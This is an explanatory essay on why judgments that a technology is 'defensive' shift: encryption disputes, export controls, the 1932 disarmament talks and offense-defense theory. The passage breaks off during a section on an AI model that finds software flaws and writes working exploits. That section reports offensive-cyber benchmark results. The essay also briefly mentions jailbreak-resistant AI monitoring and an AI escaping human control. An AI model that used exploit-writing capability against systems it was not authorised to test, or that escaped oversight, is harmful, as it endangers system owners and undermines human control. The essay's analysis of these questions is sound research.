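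American officials took Apple's side. President Trump compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China", and his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, expressed "grave concern". The FBI had wanted much the same from Apple in 2016. Officials evidently see access as a security hole more readily when a foreign government would be using it.

### Scanning messages in the European Union

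The European Union has been arguing since 2022 about how to find images of child sexual abuse in private messages. The European Commission originally proposed orders that could make services scan even end-to-end encrypted messages. For those messages, the scanning would have to happen on the user's phone, before encryption or after decryption. This method, called client-side scanning, compares each picture with a list of known abuse images. The cipher stays intact, but software on the phone inspects the message and can report it.

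According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity, calls the technology for matching known images effective and privacy-preserving. A group of security researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everybody's devices. The charity is right that a matching program need not show anyone the pictures that don't match. The researchers worry about the list of known images, which users cannot inspect and a later government could extend to political images.

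Opponents of scanning have so far mostly kept encrypted messages exempt. A temporary law that runs until April 3, 2028 lets companies scan messages voluntarily, but it does not apply to end-to-end encrypted ones. Negotiators from the Commission, the Parliament and the member states had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law too. The Parliament wants a judge to approve searches of specific suspects, while at least nine member states want companies to be free to look for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for adults approaching children.

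The provisional agreement looked shaky by December 2026. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that a leaked proposal by the Irish presidency of the EU Council would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), an appeal by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, publicized an open letter from nearly 600 scientists opposing indiscriminate scanning.

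Germany's government has a split similar to the American one. It ruled out scanning without suspicion in 2025, but Reuter reports that campaigners accuse the interior ministry of supporting voluntary scanning of that kind in the negotiations. The campaigners have asked the justice minister to intervene. The negotiators plan to finish on December 8, and if they fail, the temporary law stays in force.

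## What makes a defensive label change?

Hardly anyone disputes that a good cipher with a long enough key is far harder to break than to use, but people have disagreed on almost everything else about encryption. The table lists some of the best-known judgments since the Second World War and the main claim behind each.

| Year | Who judged | Judgment | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postwar to 1996 | US State Department | Military equipment that needs a licence | Who gains |
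| 1977 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman | DES keys are too short | Technical |
| 1993 | White House (Clipper chip) | Good protection if the government can get the keys | Who gains |
| 1996 | National Research Council committee | Wider use does more good than harm | Overall risk |
| 2000 | US Commerce Department | Fine for most foreign buyers, less so for foreign governments | Who gains |
| 2014 | FBI director James Comey | A way for suspects to escape the law | Who gains |
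| 2016 | NSA director Michael Rogers | Essential to the country's future | Overall risk |
| 2022 | National Academies committee | AES has a comfortable margin against known attacks | Technical |
| 2024 | UK National Cyber Security Centre | Lawyers should encrypt their iCloud backups | Who gains |
| 2025 | UK Home Office | Apple must stay able to read those backups | Who gains |
| 2026 | NSA | Users should replace the common 256-bit elliptic curves quickly | Technical |

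Several of these judgments also assumed a second claim, so the last column is open to argument, but the three technical judgments are compatible. Each is about whether a particular key length or algorithm is strong enough, and all assume that some form of encryption will defeat the attacker. The other judgments contradict one another. In the British case, one government made contradictory judgments within months.

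In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann predicted that any separation of a technology into useful and harmful subjects would probably dissolve within a decade (quoted in Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). Encryption only partly fits his prediction. The export limit on key length disappeared within eight years, but ciphers as a class stayed on the munitions list for decades.

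### Which status quo a defense protects

A defense against people protects somebody by stopping somebody else, so the label can change when a different person judges the technology. The blog post *Beyond Defensive Technology* avoids deciding who deserves protection by defining a technology as defensive if it helps preserve the status quo. Such a technology might secure things against change, as encryption and firewalls do, give early warning, as tests for new pathogens do, or limit damage and speed recovery, as sprinklers and insurance do. The definition therefore covers protection against accidental fires, which the cost ratio leaves out.

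A technology can be defensive in this sense and still do harm. The post gives the example of encryption, which can keep hackers away from dangerous biological information but can also hide images of child abuse. Research on making AI models resist jailbreaks has the same problem. A dictator could install AI monitoring software on every computer in the country, and if the software resisted jailbreaks, dissidents couldn't trick it into ignoring them. The post suggests that developers might release a defensive technology anyway if it would protect many people and its misusers would harm few. Judging whether that is true requires a forecast of overall risk, which the definition doesn't help anyone make.

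The definition also leaves open which status quo counts. The British government says its notice to Apple only maintains an ability the police already had. Apple's customers could reply that the police could rarely read private conversations months later until people started having them on their phones. Both sides can claim to be preserving the status quo because they start from different dates.

### How negotiators classify a technology

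Export officials avoid much of this argument because their rules don't require them to decide whether a technology is defensive. Evans's doctoral thesis, *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2009), draws on interviews with officials and traces how items got onto the shared list of dual-use goods. An item qualifies if it is a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. The member states also consider whether they can control its export, whether they can specify it clearly, whether countries outside the arrangement sell it, and whether another agreement already covers it. None of these tests depends on whether the item protects or harms people. An item can therefore lose its place on the list because countries outside the arrangement have started selling it, even though the item itself hasn't changed.

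In 1991 the Western allies restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 12.5 million theoretical operations a second. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 million, about 15,000 times higher. Officials at first worried about what the Soviet Union could build for itself, but after its collapse they looked at what ordinary households and businesses could buy. Changing the list could take two years or more, while computing power doubled every 18 to 24 months, so the delegations had to guess how fast computers would be when a new limit took effect. Buyers could also link ordinary computers into a cluster that exceeded the limit. The states eventually put more emphasis on controlling software and know-how.

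Negotiators added quantum cryptography to the control list. It uses the quantum properties of particles to deliver a key in a way that should reveal any eavesdropper. Britain proposed controlling it in 2004, on the initiative of a security group within GCHQ. An American official told Evans that it was "not really cryptography", because it delivers a key and encrypts nothing. The negotiators listed it under cryptography anyway, since they could control the key-delivery equipment. The cipher used with it, the one-time pad, dates from around 1919 and is too simple and widely known to control.

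There was little argument over adding the new form of encryption to the control list, partly because existing exemptions already covered banking and mass-market products. A former British official told Evans that he saw no reason to leave it off. The United States had lifted most of its limits on retail encryption four years earlier, but the new form still went into the old category.

Evans uses legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term "incompletely theorised agreement" to describe Wassenaar. The states agree on the wording of an entry but disagree about what the technology is and why it matters. Some preferred a vague entry for quantum cryptography because a detailed one might have shown other governments how to build it. Identical wording in forty countries' rules is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they agree about the technology. Evans left the encryption dispute of the late 1990s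 out of his study because he couldn't access many of the primary sources, so he offers only indirect evidence about that period.

### The same tool at a larger scale

A technology can also switch from helping attackers to helping defenders as both sides use more of it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* explains why with the example of a border wall. If a country walls off half its border, an invader can go around the wall. Walling off the other half doubles the cost but much more than doubles the protection, because it closes the gap.

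They found the same pattern in a model of the search for software flaws. An attacker wants a zero-day, a flaw that the defender doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Suppose that a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If the two sets of discoveries are unrelated, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D) ÷ N

flaws that the defender missed. With 10 flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker holds 0.9 zero-days on average. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5, and if each side finds all ten, it falls to zero.

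In a hypothetical program with 10 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker gains from a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The chance of a successful attack is the chance that the attacker has at least one such flaw, which is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Average zero-days the attacker holds | Chance of holding at least one |
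|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% |

Risk rises as flaw-finding tools improve from 0.1 to 0.5 and falls as they improve from 0.5 to 0.99. Assessors who watched these two periods separately would disagree about whether the tools help attackers or defenders, and each would be right about the period they watched. The risk is the same at 0.1 and at 0.9, so measuring current risk doesn't tell a funder whether better tools would raise or lower it.

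Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on some strong assumptions. They assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, though programmers add them all the time. They also assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender because the defender will fix them. For that reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automated tools ambiguous.

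Most importantly, defenders must be able to cover nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defense, because interceptors fired in large numbers would get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor protecting a ship has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target. On average, 2 missiles get through when 10 face 10 interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 face 100. The ship is much more likely to sink in the second case, even though the interceptors are equally good.

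Many defenders of computer systems also never come close to full coverage. In the 10-flaw illustration, if the attacker finds each flaw with probability 0.9 and the defender with probability 0.1, the attacker holds about eight zero-days on average. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They argue that such businesses have been fairly safe because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all, and that AI will remove this protection by making attacks cheaper.

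Every bit added to a cipher's key favors the defender, but the software that runs the cipher has flaws that either side can find. This helps explain why experts' judgments about AES have been steadier than judgments about the security of phones.

### Who gets a technology first

Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mainly studies whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. In an appendix, he presents a simple model in which faster science shifts the balance toward defense.

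The model starts with a stock of scientific discoveries that grows at a rate g each year. A share s of them lead to safe capabilities and a share o to offensive ones. Large organizations, such as governments, can use a new capability immediately. Small groups have to wait T years for it to become affordable. Clancy assumes that only small groups use the offensive capabilities, because most people don't want to cause mass harm, and those who do can't recruit openly. The ratio of defensive capabilities to offensive ones in use is then

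s(1 + g)ᵀ ÷ o.

The ratio rises with g because large organizations are always T years ahead, and they gain more new capabilities in those years when science moves faster. If safe and offensive discoveries are equally common and the delay is 20 years, defenders have about 1.22 capabilities for each one that attackers have when the stock grows by 1 percent a year, 1.49 at 2 percent, and 1.81 at 3 percent.

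Clancy also considers what would happen if AI gave small groups immediate access to a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio then becomes s ÷ (o × [x + (1 − x) ÷ (1 + g)ᵀ]). At 3 percent growth, immediate access to half of those capabilities cuts the defenders' advantage from 1.81 to about 1.29. If x is 1, the ratio is s ÷ o, and the speed of science doesn't affect it.

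Encryption doesn't fit the assumption that attackers are small. The NSA and the Chinese state are among the best-equipped attackers, and many of those who need protection from them are individuals or small companies. If large organizations attack and small ones defend, the ratio becomes s ÷ (o(1 + g)ᵀ), and faster science helps the attackers. Export controls would make this worse, because they lengthen T for foreign hospitals and banks as well as foreign armies. The model can therefore support either label, depending on who attacks and who has to wait.

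The effect may also be too small to matter much for policy. Clancy was surprised to find that it barely changed his results. He assumed that an extra year of better science would reduce the annual danger from engineered pandemics by 0.26 percent. This reduction made the extra science 6 percent more valuable when he used risk estimates from subject experts in a forecasting tournament. It made no visible difference when he used the much lower estimates of generalist forecasters with good track records.

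### Ransomware

Encryption can also harm the owner of the data. In 1996 two cryptographers, Adam Young and Moti Yung, described a virus that would use public-key encryption for extortion. The virus creates a random key on the victim's computer, encrypts the files with it, encrypts that key with the attacker's public key, and erases the unencrypted copy of the key. Recovering the files then requires the attacker's secret key, which experts cannot find by taking the virus apart. An earlier extortion program, spread on floppy disks in 1989, had used a shared-key cipher, so researchers could work out the key from the program and help victims recover their files.

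Criminals needed years to turn ransomware into a large business, partly because they had no easy way to collect the money anonymously. Bitcoin provided one, and a program called CryptoLocker used it successfully in 2013. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that ransomware victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024, not counting repairs and lost work.

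Encryption still protects files from anyone without the key, but in a ransomware attack the person without the key is the files' owner. The judgment about who gains from encryption changed because somebody found a new use for the same mathematics. Weaker encryption wouldn't have helped much. Victims could have broken keys that met the old export limits, but extortionists have no reason to obey export rules. Backup copies that the ransomware can't reach help victims more.

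Ransomware's billion dollars a year is small beside the online trade that encryption protects, so it probably doesn't reverse the judgment that encryption reduces overall risk. But it does show how incomplete such judgments can be, since locking up other people's files was not among the dangers American officials warned about in the 1990s, when their concern was people hiding their own messages.

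### Did the labels simply follow institutional interests?

A more cynical explanation is that institutions call encryption dangerous when it hinders their work and protective when it helps. Much of the table fits this explanation. The State Department took its advice from the NSA, which read foreign messages, and Comey's FBI needed evidence from phones. The British agency that recommended encrypted backups is responsible for keeping hackers out.

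Evans found signs of self-interest at Wassenaar too. An official told him that countries could use the definitions on the list "as a trade measure within the regime". The United States argued for low limits on computers, then let its own companies export much faster machines under general licences. European Union rules copied the Wassenaar limits directly, so European companies couldn't do the same. The official doubted that the Americans had planned this, at least at first.

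An agency's interests explain its disagreements with other agencies better than its changes of position. The NSA has long had to protect American communications as well as read foreign ones. Landau (2015), in *Under the Radar*, describes how Google asked the NSA for help after intruders got into Gmail accounts and stole intellectual property. She thinks the request was sensible, despite the agency's record of warrantless wiretapping, because no other government agency had the expertise. An agency with both jobs has reasons to call encryption both a danger and a protection, so its interests alone don't explain why its director praised encryption in 2016.

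The 1996 National Research Council report, which urged the government to promote the widespread use of encryption, is harder to explain by institutional self-interest. The committee said its members had experience in law enforcement, intelligence, civil liberties, diplomacy, trade and the computer business (statement copied to a mailing list by Gillogly, 1996). No single institution's interest united them. They could still have shared a blind spot, and they did not foresee that within twenty years encryption would be on by default on billions of phones.

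Institutional interest can distort technical judgments as well. NIST approved Dual EC, the random number generator with the suspected NSA backdoor, as secure. But in 2007, six years before the news reports about the NSA, two Microsoft researchers publicly showed how such a backdoor could work. They could do this because the design was public and anyone could check the mathematics. No similar check could have shown whether a cipher sold abroad would help foreign armies more than foreign hospitals.

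## How have such judgments fared for other technologies?

Encryption might be unusually hard to label as offensive or defensive, because banks, spies and extortionists can all use the same cipher. But governments also couldn't agree on a list of offensive weapons in 1932, even though weapons of war seem easier to classify, since a fortress, for example, can't be used to invade another country.

### Listing offensive weapons in 1932

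Sixty-one states sent delegations to the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. In April they accepted the principle of banning certain types of weapons altogether. Committees on land, naval and air forces had to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defense or most threatening to civilians. The hope, much like Bostrom's seventy years later, was that every country would be safer if all of them gave up the tools of invasion and kept the tools of defense.

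The naval committee concluded that nearly all naval weapons were both offensive and defensive, and that a purely technical test was "very difficult, if not impossible". It gave up trying to write a single text, so its report in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932) is mostly a series of national statements. The table gives the main positions, including those on tanks.

| Weapon | Delegations that denied it was specifically offensive | Delegations that called it specifically offensive |
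|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Australia, Britain, Japan, United States | China and Italy; 17 others above a certain size |
| Aircraft carriers | Argentina, Australia, Britain, France, United States | Japan and 15 others, including Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union |
| Submarines | Britain, France, Japan and several countries with small navies | Brazil, Soviet Union, United States; nine others if the submarine is large |
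| River gunboats | Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia | Germany, Hungary, Italy and the Soviet Union, above 250 tons |
| Tanks | France, below 70 tons; Britain, below 25 tons | Many delegations, at any weight |

Countries tended to find their own weapons defensive. The United States, Britain and Japan had the three largest battleship fleets. Germany classed battleships as offensive if they exceeded 10,000 tons and had guns larger than 11 inches. The Treaty of Versailles had imposed those limits on Germany after the First World War, and its new "pocket battleships" were built up to them. Time reported that a French delegate called the pocket battleship definitely offensive, and that his German counterpart replied by citing the wartime blockade of German ports by big ships.

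The French position on tanks had a technical basis. The committee's experts thought no tank then planned for field armies could assault a modern fort, and the French estimated that a tank capable of this would have to weigh at least 70 tons. France's heaviest tank, the Char 2C, weighed about 69 tons. Britain's limit was 25 tons in May and, according to Hansard (1932), 20 tons by July. The medium tanks in British service weighed well under both limits.

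In a telegram to Washington on May 31, Hugh Gibson, the acting head of the American delegation, blamed the failure to define tanks on the "political preoccupations" of the technical experts. He wrote that the defeated powers wanted to abolish every weapon the peace treaties denied them, and that France wanted no limits on mechanized warfare. But his own delegation had classified submarines as offensive but not battleships, which suited the US Navy.

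The British weight limit on tanks would not have helped France much. Germany invaded in May 1940 with about 2,400 tanks, none of which weighed more than 25 tons and most of which weighed less than 12.

Self-interest doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The air committee pointed out that short-range aircraft could threaten a small country whose cities lay near the border, but not a country surrounded by ocean. China and Italy argued that submarines were defensive as long as other navies had battleships, and would become offensive if battleships disappeared. Other delegations thought that every naval weapon is offensive when an aggressor uses it and defensive when the victim does.

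Some of the judgments were good. Japan's delegation called aircraft carriers highly suitable for surprise attacks, even though Japan had carriers itself. Nine years later, Japan used six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor.

The one unanimous report came from a 14-country committee on chemical, bacteriological and incendiary weapons, which could agree because it considered whom a weapon harms and left open whether it favors attack. According to the League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932), most members thought poison gas was specifically offensive, while others thought it might help both sides equally. The committee dropped that argument because all its members agreed that gas threatens civilians, since nobody can control it after its release. It condemned germ weapons as "particularly odious" without needing any of the three tests. Governments eventually banned germ weapons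 in a 1972 treaty and chemical weapons in a 1993 one.

The conference never produced a treaty, and Germany walked out in October 1933. The air committee had voted 22 to 7 against a German proposal to class all military aviation as offensive. In March 1933 Britain proposed abolishing bombers except for police purposes in remote regions. *War from Air*, a newspaper report from Geneva, describes the uproar when delegates took up the British proposal in late May. Critics asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy the fruits of civilization while people nearer the capital went without.

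### The scholars' dispute

Political scientists took up the problem again in the 1970s. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined how one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbors less safe, so that they arm too. He argued that this problem eases when defense has the advantage, and also when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. If both conditions hold, states can protect themselves without frightening anyone. Even if attacking is easier, states can show peaceful intentions by buying only defensive weapons, provided others can tell them from offensive ones.

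Jervis classed a weapon as defensive if it could keep an enemy out without helping its owner invade. A fortress passes this test because it protects only the place where it stands. But he accepted that no simple definition would work and that his test would fail for many weapons. Anti-aircraft missiles, for example, seem to pass, yet in October 1973 Egypt used them to shield its troops as they attacked across the Suez Canal.

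Jack Levy's *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) criticizes the idea more thoroughly. Levy found that writers had used the phrase for several different things, including how easily an army can take territory, how large a force the attacker needs and how much a state gains by striking first. A theory that holds for one meaning may fail for another. Nuclear missiles, for example, make it easy to destroy a city but almost suicidal to conquer a country that has them. Buterin classes them as favoring offense, but someone concerned with conquest could class them as favoring defense.

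Levy also compared historians' judgments of the offense-defense balance in European warfare since the Middle Ages. They agreed about some periods and contradicted one another about others, and he concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful. Those historians had the benefit of hindsight, which anyone classifying a new technology lacks.

Glaser and Kaufmann responded to such criticism by defining their cost ratio for a particular pair of states. They also assumed that both sides would use their forces well, so that poor generalship wouldn't distort the result. Besides technology, their calculation includes geography, force size, nationalism and how easily a conqueror can use captured resources.

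This removes much of the vagueness, but it means a tank can't be classified as offensive or defensive in itself. A tank changes the ratio between France and Germany by a different amount than it changes the ratio between the United States and Japan. The article proposes a way to measure the balance and does not classify a list of weapons, so it provides no evidence about how often such classifications turn out to be right.

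Keir Lieber came closer to a test in *War and the Engineers* (2005). Offense-defense theorists commonly hold that inventions that improve mobility help the attacker and those that improve firepower help the defender. Lieber checked this against railways, the rifles and artillery that preceded the First World War, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He concluded that these technologies seldom shaped the outcomes of wars as the theory predicts, and that leaders rarely started wars because they thought a new weapon had made attacking easier. For example, Germany won in 1940 even though France and its allies had more tanks, which suggests that how the Germans used their tanks mattered more than having them. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and critics can dispute his reading of each.

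Van Evera, who defends offense-defense theory, thinks that offense dominance is "more often imagined than real" and that nobody understands the causes of this illusion well. The usual example is 1914, when European armies planned rapid offensives and ran into machine guns and trenches. Lieber has argued that German commanders foresaw a long war, however, so scholars disagree even about what those judging the balance in 1914 believed. If Van Evera is right, people usually err by overrating attack, and a funder who does the same will overestimate threats.

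Even a correct judgment that a technology is defense-dominant would not settle how risky it is overall. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a mathematical model of two rival states to show that, under certain conditions, making attack easier can lead to better outcomes for them. This contradicts the usual view that a shift toward offense is always harmful. Because the model is simplified and treats each state as a unified actor, it shows that the usual view can fail but not how often it does.

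### Five technologies that divide well-informed people

Nielsen illustrates the disagreements he has met with five examples. The table adds the main claim at stake in each dispute.

| Technology | Why it might protect | Why it might harm | Main claim in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-strike nuclear forces, which can retaliate after an attack | They discourage anyone from starting a nuclear war | They can devastate a country, and might also serve for a first strike | Overall risk |
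| Missile shields | They stop incoming missiles | They make it safer for their owner to attack first | Overall risk |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They might help people keep up with advanced AI | Companies or governments might use them to influence or dominate people | Who gains |
| Vaccines | They prevent disease | One side could deny them to another, or immunize itself and spread the disease | Who gains |
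| Geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate | It might limit global warming | It might disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it | Overall risk |

A missile shield is far more useful to a country that starts a war than to one that is attacked. This is the least obvious of these cases, because the shield does stop missiles. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a shield that stops 90 percent of incoming missiles. If its rival launches everything, 100 missiles get through, which is a catastrophe. But if the country with the shield first destroys 900 of its rival's missiles on the ground, the rival can launch only 100 back, and 10 get through. Many physicists doubted that President Reagan's proposed shield would work, but the argument about first strikes applies even to a shield that works.

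A rival's reaction to a missile shield depends on when the shield appears. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen notes that it matters whether an effective shield comes before or after many countries have deployed long-range missiles. The same judgment about a shield could therefore be right or wrong depending on the order of events.

A second-strike force protects nothing directly, so the costs of attacking and protecting hardly apply to it. If it works, it does so by deterring an enemy. Nielsen thinks whether the force favors defense may depend on its owner's institutions and military doctrine, its owner's relations with other countries, and how easily its owner could convert it for a first strike, none of which is a property of the missiles.

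Hardly anyone disputes that vaccines protect the people who get them. Nielsen thinks they clearly reduce risk overall, but he cites cases in which invaders supposedly infected native populations with smallpox while relying on their own immunity. It is less clear whether brain-computer interfaces favor defense, because the same connection that might help a person think could give someone else access to that person's brain. Nielsen adds that such devices might help against an AI that had escaped human control and still create new opportunities for misuse.

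Geoengineering divides people partly because they have different versions in mind. Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms that would let random individuals alter the climate drastically on their own. Someone who wants governments to cool the planet cautiously could accept that warning and still support research. The climate scientist Alan Robock, whom Nielsen cites for the monsoon risk, objects to effects that even a careful government program could cause.

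Apart from the doubts about Reagan's shield, the main dispute in these five examples is not about whether the device does its job. Nielsen chose the examples to show ambiguity, so they don't show how common such ambiguity is.

### Bostrom's list, two decades on

Bostrom's 2002 paper, which named differential technological development, also listed technologies that seemed especially worth promoting because they would reduce many kinds of risk. One was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others were surveillance, information technology and ways of making humans more intelligent, and Bostrom saw a strong initial case for pursuing these three "as vigorously as possible".

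He knew that superintelligence was dangerous, but he argued that it should come before nanotechnology. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and an early superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology. That would shorten the period in which self-copying robots existed without adequate defenses against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

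Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped the people building destructive robots more than the people building defenses. He suspects that few people now would count work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, and wonders whether this is simply because people's worries have changed. Around 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI, but by 2024 the reverse was true. He also expects surveillance to increase risk unless someone designs it very carefully.

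The original judgment may still have been right, even though opinion has changed. Bostrom's reasoning was conditional, and nobody has built the robots he feared, so his preferred sequence has not been tested. Nielsen has moved partway toward him and finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence to develop defenses may become essential. But a funder who had followed the 2002 list would have accelerated the technology that many people concerned with catastrophic risk now most want to slow down. It is hard to blame this on careless reading, because the list came from the person who invented the policy.

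### Counting agreement

Examples like these show that experts can disagree, but a funder would also want to know how often they do. A well-documented case in biology gives a few numbers. By 2011, two laboratories, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The work might help health officials recognize dangerous strains in the wild, or help someone make one.

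The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on such research, unanimously recommended that the journals leave out key details. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers, along with new information about the experiments. It voted unanimously to support publishing the Wisconsin paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the Rotterdam one.

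The board was thus unanimous in one season and split 12–6 in the next. With that split, two members picked at random would agree 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if everyone had tossed a coin. This isn't a fair measure of expert agreement in general, because the case was a famous borderline one and the members had talked to one another. One board and two papers are also too little evidence to establish any rate. The members had good reason to change their votes, since they knew more in March than before.

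Forecasts of technology are more numerous. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected in 1967 to arrive by the end of the century. Evaluators judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but the share was about 80 percent in computing and communications. In a 2018 assessment, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti rated the overall accuracy of 1990s forecasts about the military technology of 2020 as quite high.

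These studies scored predictions of whether a technology would arrive and what it would be able to do. Someone who labels a technology defensive also has to foresee who will use it and how others will respond. A forecaster in 1967 could have correctly predicted the spread of home computers without foreseeing ransomware.

Even predictions about how a technology will physically behave can be wrong. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen retells the story of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play no part. They belonged to the community of physicists that understood such bombs best and had earlier calculated, correctly, that a hydrogen bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere.

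### Where the label has held

Nielsen counts flame-retardant building materials and better safety engineering in aircraft as clearly risk-reducing. He writes that as of 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, which covers materials, building codes, and fire detection and response. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell nearly fortyfold, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

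Metal fatigue, like fire, doesn't adapt to defenses, and almost nobody wants a building to burn or a plane to crash. The claim about who gains therefore needs little argument, and the technical claim answers much of the question about overall risk. Failures also become public quickly. After a feature meant to keep the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX from rising too far helped cause crashes in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash.

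The judgment that a technology is defense-dominant is less secure when the harm is slow. Builders used asbestos because it resists fire, but its fibers cause cancers that appear decades later. In 1977 the United States banned children's nightclothes treated with a flame retardant called Tris after researchers linked it to cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, and about forty years passed before scientists realized that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer. All three products gave the protection that people bought them for, but the claims about their overall risk failed even though no attacker was involved.

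The good record is also partly due to hindsight. Nielsen remarks that it is often reasonably clear whether a current technology raises or lowers risk, but much harder to foresee the long-run effects of a new one. People now judge fire codes and aircraft engineering after many decades of use, during which engineers dropped the parts that failed. A funder choosing between asbestos and its alternatives in 1930 would not have had that evidence.

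The judgment that aviation is defense-dominant is also weaker when there is an attacker. After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that an intruder could not force open. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock his captain out and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may well have saved more lives than that, but nobody knows how many hijackings they prevented.

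## Do AI systems that find software flaws help defenders more than attackers?

AI systems that find software flaws have helped the large companies that got the best tools first, and there is little evidence so far that attackers gained from those companies' discoveries. It is less clear whether other defenders have benefited. Software flaws are better documented than hijackings that never happened, because each publicly disclosed flaw usually gets a CVE number in an international catalogue, and separate lists record which flaws attackers have used. AI flaw-finding is therefore probably the best-measured current test of whether a technology is defense-dominant.

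### One skill, two uses

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model needs only a short instruction and access to a program to start looking for flaws. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), it reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests its guesses, and returns a report with a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). A defender can use the exploit to confirm that the flaw is real, but an attacker can use it to break in.

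The model can hack because it reasons better about code and acts more autonomously, not because Anthropic trained it to hack. A developer who wants a model that is good at programming will therefore probably get one that is good at finding flaws too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that scores on CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026.

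After finding a flaw, a defender has to fix it, release the fix and get people to install it, while an attacker needs one flaw that still works against one target. Somebody else may also find the same flaw before the fix is installed. The earlier illustration with 10 flaws left out these steps by assuming that defenders fix whatever they find.

Before there was much data, credible commentators took both sides, as Murphy and Stone observed in 2025. Optimists hoped that companies would use AI to prove mathematically that their software behaves as intended. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, summarize the pessimists' case: an attacker needs only one success, fixes are slow and expensive to deploy, and attackers can tolerate tools that often fail. In April 2026 the governor of the Bank of England said that Anthropic's new model might "crack the whole cyber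 risk world open."

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. On April 7, 2026, it announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, selected organizations would get access for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations also got access at launch. IBM joined in May, and on June 2 Anthropic added roughly 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

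The partners got a much better tool than anyone else had. On ExploitBench, a US government test that measures the share of attack goals a model achieves, Mythos Preview scored 57. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41, Anthropic's best public model scored 38, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

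Anthropic chose its partners based on a claim about who gains. Firms in China and Russia could not join, because Anthropic already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers, who earn rewards called bug bounties for finding flaws in other companies' software, did not get access either. These exclusions left a lot of software out of a program meant to make software safer, but they also made it possible to measure the program's effects.

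### What the companies with access found

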